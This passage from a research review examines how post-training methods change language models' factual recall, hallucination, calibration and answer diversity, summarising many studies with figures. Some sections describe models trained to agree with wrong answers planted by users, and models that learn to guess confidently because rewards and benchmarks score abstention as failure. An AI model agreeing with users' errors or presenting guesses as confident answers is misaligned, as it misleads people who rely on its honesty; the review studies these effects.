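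The way GRPO, the algorithm used for RLVR here, weights answers helps explain this result. For each question, GRPO subtracts the average reward of the five answers from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the five rewards. If one answer in five is correct, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2. If four are correct, each gets (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = 0.5. If all five are correct, each gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

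The model also learns nothing from a hard question, meaning one whose answer it seldom produces, when all five attempts fail. But it saw each question eight times, for 40 attempts in all. An answer with a probability of 0.5% has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 40 attempts, and that chance grows as training on other questions improves recall. When the answer appears, it gets the largest weight. Yang and colleagues did not sort the questions by how well known their subjects were, so the finding doesn't show that obscure facts make the best training data.

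### Other ways of scoring the answers

The way the reward was computed mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Llama reached 46.4% on Natural Questions both with GRPO and with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF. It reached only 32.1% when Yang and colleagues required an exact match with the answer key instead of having a language model judge whether the answer was correct. Exact matching gives no reward to a right answer in unexpected words, so it removes many of the rare successes that training depends on.

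Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found similar gains for a model that reasons before answering. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA with a reward for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, a gain that could be due to chance. Training the model to imitate its own successful reasoning helped less, raising its TriviaQA accuracy to 63.8%.

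The trained model's gain on TriviaQA was 27 points by exact match but 10 under looser scoring, because it had learned to give short answers. Its reasoning did not clearly improve. On many of the questions it newly got right, the model stated the correct answer earlier in its reasoning instead of working towards it in more steps.

*Beyond Math and Code* tests a reward that includes a bonus for familiarity. For each sentence, a program looks up how often the subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. The model loses 0.2 points if they never do and gains 0.1 if they do at least 20 times. In a manual check of 700 sentences, 24% of those with no co-occurrences were correct, compared with 81% of those with at least 20.

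Llama 3.2 3B scored 18.5% on PopQA before training. It reached 20.1% with rewards for correctness and format, 21.1% with rewards for familiarity and format, and 26.3% with all three. When the researchers trained six models with all three rewards, accuracy also rose for the least popular quarter of subjects, so a mild bonus for familiarity need not harm rare facts. This bonus differs from a rater's typicality bias because it depends on whether two things appear together in an encyclopaedia, so a famous name attached to the wrong award would often earn nothing. The researchers did not break down results by popularity for the runs that omitted either the correctness or the familiarity reward, so the familiarity bonus may still have shifted the gains towards popular facts.

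They also tested a reward called KnowRL, which gives some credit for declining to answer. Training with it lowered Qwen3 4B's PopQA score from 17.7% to 11.4%, and longer training increased refusals without improving accuracy. PopQA gives no credit for a refusal, so the lower score doesn't show that the model lost facts.

### How unfamiliar examples teach a model to guess

Several earlier experiments varied the data instead of the reward. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a model can't learn a useful rule from questions whose answers it doesn't know. It can still reduce its average loss by giving the same "blind guess" to all of them. In SFT, the lowest-loss guess assigns each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar training examples.

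The researchers tested this with Llama 2 7B on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. One version of the training data spread the correct answers to unfamiliar questions evenly over options A to D, and another split them evenly between B and C. After training on the second version, the model increasingly split its probability between B and C as test questions became less familiar, whatever the right answer was.

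When TriviaQA questions that the model could not answer were labelled "I don't know" in training, it learned to give that response to new unfamiliar questions. It did not learn this when the same number of "I don't know" labels were given to random questions.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar default, which depended on how wrong answers were scored relative to "I don't know". In one experiment, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so an answer with probability p of being right earned 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, guessing was always at least as good as abstaining, and the trained models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When it scored zero, answering was better only if p was above 60%, and the models abstained on unfamiliar questions. Yang and colleagues' reward gives zero for both a wrong answer and a refusal,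 so it always favours a guess.

Reward models gave high scores to unfamiliar claims in general, including false ones, when all the unfamiliar examples in their training data were true, and low scores when those examples were all false. A reward model can therefore favour unfamiliar claims, the opposite of typicality bias, if its training data contain many unfamiliar true statements.

Kang and colleagues saw this in a test with biographies and plots of books and films. A reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5 overrated unfamiliar claims, while one trained on answers from Llama 2 itself did not. Reinforcement learning with the second reward model led to far fewer false statements and about as many true ones.

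*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) shows that finetuning on little-known facts can also damage a model's recall of facts it has stored. In the paper's cleanest experiment, every training answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One training set asked about well-known subjects and the other about obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. The test used the same three types of question with different answers. Llama 2 7B scored 44.5% after training on the well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones. The gap was small for the most popular fifth of test subjects and widened as the researchers added less popular ones. Both finetuned models did better than the base model, which scored 20.1%, partly because training had taught them the question format.

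Ghosal and colleagues explain the gap with a simplified one-layer model. A question about someone's occupation contains two clues, the person's name and the word "occupation". If the link between the name and the answer is weak, the model more easily learns to rely on "occupation", which makes "actor" a plausible guess. Because the word appears in every question of that type, the change also affects answers about other people.

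In the simplified model, the facts stay in one set of parameters, but a change in another set prevents the model from using them. Measurements in a Llama 7B model fit this explanation, because the version trained on obscure subjects attended less to the subjects' names.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that the hardest questions are the most useful for RLVR. They probably differ because the training answers come from different sources. SFT pushes the model towards the answer in the dataset even if the model would never have produced it, which encourages guessing from the type of question. RLVR reinforces an answer only after the model has produced it. But Ghosal and colleagues ranked facts by page views, while Yang and colleagues ranked them by the model's own success rate, and neither group trained with both methods on the same split.

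### Ordinary alignment and false claims

Lin, Gao and colleagues found in *FLAME* (2024) that the source of the training answers matters for preference training too. They trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies and measured the share of claims that were correct. With a few examples in the prompt, the base model reached 39.1%, or 55.4% if it could also consult retrieved documents. SFT on the answers written with retrieval gave 35.7%, slightly worse than the 37.9% from SFT on the model's own unaided answers.

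DPO made the difference much larger. With the better-informed answers as the preferred ones and the unaided answers as the rejected ones, accuracy fell to 23.5%, and false claims rose to 34.9 per biography. When both answers in each pair came from the unaided model and an automatic fact-checker chose between them, accuracy rose to 41.6%. In both cases the preferred answers were more accurate than the rejected ones. Lin and colleagues attribute the harm to the model learning to make claims it had no stored facts to support.

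They then applied an ordinary alignment procedure to the much larger Llama 2 70B. SFT used answers written by people, and DPO used pairs of answers that the SFT model itself had judged. The table gives the results for biographies of 183 people.

| Version of Llama 2 70B | Share of claims correct | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with five examples | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
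| After SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After SFT and ordinary DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| After SFT and DPO with added factuality pairs | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 |

Most of the decline in accuracy came at the SFT stage. Because the judge favoured longer answers, ordinary DPO then lengthened the average biography by about a fifth, which added both correct and false claims. On a set of other factual prompts, ordinary DPO raised the share of correct claims from 38.6% to 41.6%, but it also raised the number of false claims. The experiment shows that preference training can lead a model to make more claims than it can support, but it doesn't show that the model lost any facts. It also provides no evidence about human raters, since the model judged its own answers.

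Olmo 3 made fewer unsupported claims in its biographies after DPO, so DPO does not always increase false claims. Becker and colleagues limited SFT examples to facts the base model had already learned, on the premise that unfamiliar training answers cause harm.

Two experiments did use human preferences, and they found opposite effects. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 human preferences that Anthropic collected on helpfulness and harmlessness. They applied SFT on the preferred answers, then either PPO or DPO. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%.

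Most of that fall also came at the SFT stage, where the models imitated preferred answers without seeing any comparison. In the later open recipes for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, by contrast, DPO raised TruthfulQA scores. Those recipes mainly used language models to judge answers, but they also used newer models and different prompts, so the difference doesn't show that human judgement caused the earlier fall.

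In the other experiment, training on human preferences reduced factual errors. For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues trained T5-large, a small older model, to write paragraph-length answers to ambiguous questions. Workers compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used these preferences for RLHF. According to an automatic checker, the share of sentences without a factual error rose from 74.9% after SFT to 78.1% after RLHF. Human annotators also found far fewer factual errors after RLHF in answers to 200 test questions.

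The improvement came even though the reward model predicted held-out human choices only 57.2% of the time, slightly better than chance. It was probably possible because the prompt included passages containing the answer, so the workers could check each claim and the model could copy from the text without recalling anything. In the award question, by contrast, the rater has nothing to check a name against. The experiment is good evidence that raters prefer accurate answers when they can verify them, but it doesn't test recall of rare facts.

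Wu and colleagues also tried separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, based on errors that workers had marked. On the development set, using all three raised the share of sentences without a factual error from 73.5% to 82.5%. When the researchers removed only the accuracy reward, the share fell to 64.0%, below the starting 73.5%. The model then tended to answer without using the passages, and it made up more facts. Rewarding relevance and completeness without also rewarding accuracy can thus make a model less accurate.

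### False statements in rewarded reasoning

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, reported that a reward for correctness can also strengthen false statements a model makes before reaching the right answer. For example, a model asked to name the highest mountain might reason that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and answer "Mount Everest". The final answer is right, so training raises the probability of the whole response, including the sentence about Arizona.

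The researchers trained six open models on TriviaQA and on questions about a collection of articles and short books. They extracted false statements from reasoning that had led to a correct answer and made each one an option in a multiple-choice question. They then compared how often the model chose the false statement before the relevant training step and at later checkpoints. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points. For false statements from questions outside the training set, it rose by 0.17 points, so general sharpening doesn't explain the effect.

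The increase was nearly the same whether or not the model retracted the statement later in its reasoning. Models also became less likely to choose "none of the above", by 7.23 points on average, even though it was the right choice. A light KL penalty (β = 0.001) reduced the memorisation by only about half a point. This penalty is 10 to 100 times weaker than those typical of RLHF, so a stronger one might reduce memorisation further.

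The effect was largest for the hardest questions, probably for the same reason that hard questions helped most in Yang and colleagues' experiment. GRPO gives the greatest weight to a correct answer that is rare within its group. When the model reasons before answering, that weight also applies to any false sentences in the reasoning. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by having their models answer directly.

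The multiple-choice test overstates the practical danger in one respect, because the true fact was not among the options. The test shows only that the model came to choose one falsehood over others, not over the truth. In a separate measurement, however, the probability of the false statements rose sharply after the training step, even as accuracy on new TriviaQA questions improved by about three points over two passes through the data. The same training can therefore improve a model's final answers while reinforcing errors about other facts.

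### Reward, data and algorithm

The reward most clearly affects what a model does when it has little idea of the answer. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, changing the reward for "I don't know" was enough to make models abstain instead of guessing. The reward also determines whether training reinforces a rare correct answer, since exact matching can reject an answer that a more flexible checker would accept.

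Whether training draws on facts the model already stores or teaches it to make unsupported claims depends on the data. Lin and colleagues got opposite results from DPO when they changed the source of the answers in each pair, even though the more accurate answer was preferred in both cases. A preference dataset could therefore harm recall even if the raters are unbiased, because people or models better informed than the one being trained wrote the preferred answers.

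The choice of algorithm matters mainly because it determines whether the model learns from its own new attempts. PPO and GRPO train this way and gave similar results, while SFT and DPO on fixed examples mostly did worse. So RLHF with PPO could in principle recover rare facts as RLVR does, provided the reward model can recognise them.

None of these experiments tests that condition, because the two studies that use human preferences don't sort their results by popularity, and *Beyond Math and Code*, which does, uses no human preferences. A direct test would train the same SFT checkpoint twice, on the same prompts and with the same algorithm, once with a reward model fitted to human preferences and once with a reward for correctness. It would then compare the two models' accuracy on facts grouped by how well known they are. If typicality bias causes a loss, the model trained on preferences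 should fall furthest behind on the least-known facts, and letting raters look up the facts should narrow the gap.

PopQA is large enough for such a test. A quarter of its questions, about 3,570, would give a standard error of about 0.7 points at 20% accuracy, so a difference of two or three points between the versions would be detectable. The researchers would need to repeat each training run to rule out chance differences between runs, and to count refusals separately from wrong answers. Calderon and colleagues' storage test could then show whether any missing facts were still in the model.

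## Confidence and calibration before and after tuning

If an assistant sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers, users can't tell which ones to check. Most comparisons find that tuned models are more overconfident than base models. The comparisons differ on which stage of training causes this, and none breaks down its results by how well known the facts are.

### Calibration error and AUROC

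Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting a model's answers into groups, called bins, according to confidence. With ten bins, the first holds answers with 0–10% confidence and the last holds those with 90–100%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, acc_m is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf_m is their average confidence. Σ sums over all the bins. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula with ten bins. An ECE of 0 means that confidence equals accuracy in every bin, and 0.15 means that the two differ by 15 percentage points on average.

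Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on how answers rank by confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with two options each. It assigns its chosen option a probability of 80% on half the questions and 60% on the other half, and it is right at those rates, so its ECE is 0. Sharpening with γ = 2 squares the probabilities and rescales them. The 80% becomes 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, and the 60% becomes 69%. The model still chooses the same options, so its accuracy stays at 80% and 60%, and the ECE rises to about 0.12. The AUROC is 0.62 before and after, because sharpening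 does not change how the questions rank by confidence. Anyone who knows γ can undo the sharpening, since the square root of the new odds (16 to 1) gives the old ones (4 to 1).

A fall in AUROC is usually more serious, because it means that confidence carries less information about which answers are right. But when questions have more than two options, rescaling the probabilities can lower the AUROC by changing how answers rank by confidence. For example, if the probabilities are squared and renormalized, an answer with 50% against a single alternative stays at 50%, while one with 45% against eleven alternatives at 5% each rises to 88%. Rescaling can still reverse this change if the full set of probabilities is available.

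Either measure can mislead by itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. ECE can also improve without a change in confidence. If a model always reports 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, its ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.35.

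### Base models and GPT-4

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a rescaling argument. If a model's high-probability statements had too much probability as a group, scaling them all down by the same factor would lower the training loss. At a minimum of the loss, no such improvement is possible. The argument covers only a single probability threshold, so it doesn't guarantee calibration at every confidence level. Preference training and RLVR maximise a reward instead of minimising this loss, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

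The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU before and after post-training. It plotted the probability the model gave to each of the options A to D against how often that option was right. The pretrained model was "highly calibrated", and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. On OpenAI's other exams, accuracy barely changed after RLHF. Sharpening would change confidence without changing accuracy, which fits these results, although they come from different tests.

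GPT-4 also improved greatly on TruthfulQA after RLHF, so it became better at rejecting popular falsehoods even though its probabilities became a poorer guide to its errors. The calibration comparison covers all of GPT-4's post-training, and OpenAI did not publish the training method in detail, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change in calibration came from training on human preferences.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. The omission is especially unfortunate for Olmo 3, because its public checkpoints would let researchers compare calibration at each training stage.

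### SFT or preference training?

Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the stages of tuning. They started with LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta, and applied SFT with either Alpaca, a dataset generated by a GPT model, or OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers. They then trained an Alpaca-tuned model with PPO and a reward model based on GPT-4's rankings of answers. They measured calibration on three tasks: predicting a token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

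SFT generally worsened calibration on all three tasks, and more training worsened it further. Training on Alpaca did more harm than training on OpenAssistant. The researchers suspect this is because Alpaca's examples are more alike. Three rounds of RLHF then caused no significant further damage, so they concluded that SFT was mainly responsible for the miscalibration.

The researchers' RLHF result may not apply to stronger training. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA limited the damage when they used it for SFT, so it could have done the same during RLHF. The comparison also started from a model that SFT had already made overconfident, and the preferences came from GPT-4, not from people.

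*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six newer base models with their tuned versions on MMLU. The tuned models were given both a plain prompt and the usual chat format. Their accuracy figures are for the chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat format |
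|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every tuned model was more accurate and worse calibrated than its base model. The average ECE rose by 0.158 with the chat format and by 0.131 with the plain prompt, so most of the increase comes from the weights rather than the format. Gemma 3 27B lost 29 points of accuracy on Khalil and Mourad's questions about area but none here. A test that lists the right answer can apparently miss a loss of recall and still detect a loss of calibration.

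These figures include the model's confidence in all four options, not only the one it chose, so they are not comparable with ECE figures from other studies. The study found the same pattern as in GPT-4 in models from three other companies, but without intermediate checkpoints it can't show whether SFT, preference training or RLVR caused it.

### Overconfidence after RLVR

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with GRPO and a reward for correct answers, then tested it on five sets of competition and school problems. During training, the model's average confidence, based on its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

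Accuracy also rose, from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248, so calibration improved by that measure. But the AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749, so the model's confidence became a poorer guide to its errors. Ma and colleagues also report a calibration error for only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under their published formula, this figure could not exceed the ECE, so they presumably averaged over the overconfident bins alone.

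When the researchers asked the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, the AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance. But overconfidence did not grow by this measure, as the restricted error fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

Ma and colleagues argue that the reward causes overconfidence. The reward increases as a model shifts probability to a correct answer, until none is left for the alternatives. The model then also gives extreme probabilities on similar questions that it gets wrong. The two experiments cover mathematics and programming, where wrong answers often come from a faulty reasoning step, so the results may not hold for facts that a model either recalls or doesn't.

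### SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) included factual recall in their comparison of training methods, *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data from seven tests, one of which was TriviaQA without supporting documents. To measure confidence on TriviaQA, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The training data also included questions asking whether an answer was correct.

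| Version of Qwen3-4B | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | Average AUROC, seven tests | Average ECE, seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 54.2% | 0.829 | 0.255 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 52.5% | 0.908 | 0.050 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 54.4% | 0.869 | 0.191 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 53.3% | 0.851 | 0.172 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT gave by far the best calibration. GRPO and DPO both lowered the average ECE and raised the AUROC on TriviaQA, so Xie and colleagues' figures mostly don't support their claim that these methods made confidence less reliable. The researchers attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, but that can't explain the DPO result on TriviaQA, where accuracy fell slightly. The clearest damage was on school mathematics, where DPO lowered the AUROC from 0.773 to 0.629.

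The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was badly calibrated. On TriviaQA, its confidence was above 90% for about 69% of its answers and below 10% for another 25%, but only 54% of the answers were right. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can repair a badly calibrated model, and that GRPO and DPO do so much less well. It doesn't show what GRPO or DPO would do to a well-calibrated model.

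The training objectives help explain the difference. Suppose the model's answers to one type of question are right 70% of the time, and it must judge whether each is correct but can't tell which ones are. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 70%. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, saying "Yes" every time earns 0.70 on average, while saying it 70% of the time earns 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. The reward therefore pushes the model towards certainty even though it still can't tell which answers are right.

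Zhu and colleagues found that SFT harmed calibration, while Xie and colleagues found that it helped, probably because their training examples differed. LLaMA was trained on Alpaca to imitate another model's answers, whether or not it had any basis for them. Xie and colleagues' examples included verdicts on whether the model's own answers were right, which is the information it needs to judge its own reliability. SFT therefore doesn't always harm calibration, and claims that "tuning" does should specify the training data.

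### Agreement and ownership

If preference training rewards agreement with users, it might also make models more confident in falsehoods. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this with an exaggerated reward. The model received 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost 1 point for contradicting it, and could earn up to half a point more for confident wording.

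After 750 training steps, Qwen3-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.103 on 1,000 MMLU questions, compared with 0.097 for the original model and 0.099 for a version given supervised fine-tuning on correct trivia answers. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and p = 0.41), so the experiment found no collapse in calibration, despite the paper's title. It doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because the 95% interval for the trained model's ECE runs from 0.082 to 0.135. The training may also have had less effect because Sahoo's "base" model seems to have already been tuned as an assistant. In a check before training, it corrected the planted error in two of three prompts.

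Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found a much larger effect from who appears to have given the answer. They showed tuned models a question and an answer, placed the answer in either the model's or the user's turn of the conversation, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Depending on how they asked, average confidence on MMLU was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. On TruthfulQA, it was 8 to 11 points higher. For GPT-5.2, the increase on MMLU was 8 to 22 points.

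The extra confidence appeared for both right and wrong answers. When the researchers presented the four options one at a time as the model's own answer, its confidence in them totaled 198% to 315%, although only one can be right. When the options appeared in the user's turn, the total was 135% to 243%. Simple sycophancy would produce the opposite pattern, with more confidence in the user's answers.

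This procedure attributes to the model answers it may never have chosen, so it measures the effect of an answer's position in the conversation. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The result shows that a model asked to check its own claim about an obscure award is likely to overrate that claim. It doesn't show whether tuning created the difference between the two positions, because the researchers compared them only in tuned models.

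### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the remaining overconfidence on how developers score their models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so they favour guessing, as Yang and colleagues' reward does. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined use this scoring. A developer who picks the highest-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

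They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its average score is p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. In the award question, the model assigns the famous researcher a probability of 60%. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and answering scores 0.2 on average. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and answering scores −3 on average, so the model should abstain.

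The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't prove that test scores caused the overconfidence in released models. Kang and colleagues' experiments support part of the argument, because changing the reward for "I don't know" was enough to switch their models from guessing to abstaining. Preference training can also work against the incentive to guess, as when Olmo 3 refused far more biography requests after DPO.

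Willingness to guess is also separate from calibration. A model that always answers can still assign low probabilities to its guesses. Guessing does harm only when the user sees a fluent sentence without those probabilities.

### Guessing in current products

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that penalises guessing, built by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. An automated system wrote the 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5.

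The firm also reports what it calls the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. In the original results, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and had a rate of 26%.

Haiku had the lower rate, but it answered far fewer questions, and its answers were about as reliable as GPT-5's. GPT-5's figures imply that it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly and that about 44% of the answers it gave were right, leaving aside partially correct ones. Haiku answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, and about 42% of the answers it gave were right.

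Leading models still differed widely in late 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, in the share of questions answered correctly, so a model can know a great deal and still guess often.

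These figures compare finished products that differ in training data, methods and model size, and Artificial Analysis did not test the models' earlier checkpoints, so the results can't show that preference training caused the guessing. They do show that current training methods allow very different outcomes. The rate also depends on how confident a model must be before it answers. Two equally well-calibrated models would get different rates if one answered at 30% confidence or above and the other only at 80% or above.

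### Calibration on rare facts

None of these studies measured calibration separately for rare facts. Xie and colleagues' TriviaQA results and Zhu and colleagues' task of completing names in Wikipedia passages come closest, but both mix famous and obscure subjects. AA-Omniscience uses questions that only an expert should be able to answer, but does not rank them by how often their subjects appear in text. Badhe and colleagues' warning that heavy instruction tuning worsens calibration on rare facts is plausible, but these experiments don't test it.

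A model can be well calibrated on average but overconfident on rare facts. Suppose a model is 90% confident in every answer. It is right on 95% of common facts, which make up nine-tenths of the test, and on 45% of rare ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, even though it is overconfident by 45 percentage points on the rare facts.

Kalai and colleagues have a theoretical result about rare facts in base models. It covers arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. The exact bound subtracts a correction that shrinks as the data grows. In this example, the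 minimum error rate is about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion.

In this theorem's special sense, a "calibrated" model must state facts at roughly the same rate as the training text does. A model can avoid the errors by saying "I don't know", but it then no longer matches the text and counts as miscalibrated. Tuning that moves a model away from its original calibration can therefore make it more honest about facts that the training text barely covers, provided that the model replaces guesses with "I don't know" rather than with more confident guesses.

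## What repeated sampling shows about lost answers

When asked the same question many times, tuned models usually give more uniform answers than their base models. Researchers can't tell by measuring variety alone whether the lost answers were right or wrong. They also have to check which answers are correct.

### How researchers measure variety

Researchers sample a fixed number of answers to one prompt, often between 10 and 32, and compare their meanings. One method uses an embedding model, which turns each answer into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For K answers with vectors e₁ to e_K, the diversity score is the average distance between pairs:

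D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ cos(e_i, e_j)

The sum covers each pair once. D is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 1 if the answers have little in common. The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate the effective number of different answers. If 16 answers form two equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated between them, the Vendi score is 2.

Another way to measure variety is to cluster answers that mean the same thing and count the clusters. Researchers can identify matching answers by, for example, using a language model to check whether each implies the other.

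Both methods can fail to distinguish true answers from false ones. "Michio Sugeno won the award" and the same sentence with a famous researcher's name have similar topics and wording, so their vectors may be close even though only one sentence is true. Counting different words is even less reliable. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the stories that Olmo 3 Think wrote for the same prompt had far more varied word sequences than the base model's (0.80 against 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) but lower embedding diversity (0.20 against 0.54).

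### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

That study sampled 16 answers per prompt from each of its 13 checkpoints, on 15 tasks including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions. The table gives the average change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a share of the base model's diversity.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
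| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, average of six versions | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The researchers link Think's large loss of diversity during SFT to its training data, 2.3 million reasoning examples that all came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources, but its training started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity. SFT on the broader data raised this to 62%, so the 38% loss shown for Instruct in the table is the net result of both rounds of SFT.

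How much DPO removed also depends on how much was left. It removed 23 of Instruct's remaining 62 points (37%) and 4 of Think's remaining 38 (11%). Neither figure comes from training on human preferences.

The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety but also many of the base model's errors. They solved 50–61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

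The researchers forced the Think models to answer without written reasoning, to check whether the reasoning was making their final answers uniform. They report that this never restored diversity. Their published scores support this for most tasks, but the final Think model's diversity roughly doubled on the three summarising tasks, from 0.16 to 0.32 on one. Its summaries also became much worse, so the extra variety may have been mostly errors.

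### Errors removed and correct answers narrowed

For six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers split the loss in D into two parts by calculating D once for all 16 answers and once for the correct answers alone. On geometry problems, for example, D for all answers fell by 0.097, from 0.198 in the base model to 0.101 in the final Instruct model. D for correct answers fell by 0.058, from 0.145 to 0.087. So 60% of the loss (0.058/0.097) came from correct answers becoming more alike, and the researchers attribute the other 40% to the removal of wrong answers.

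On IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable constraints, 83% of the loss came from correct answers becoming more alike. The share was 57–64% on mathematics and less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming test. The study reports 38% for MBPP, another programming test, but its average scores imply 62% for the final Instruct model and 65% for Think. The 38% may be the share that came from removing errors, reported by mistake.

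The split is approximate because the score for correct answers requires at least two correct answers per problem. The base model's score therefore covers only the problems it solved at least twice in 16 attempts, while the tuned models' scores also cover harder ones. This matters most on HumanEval, where only 1.6% of the base model's attempts were correct.

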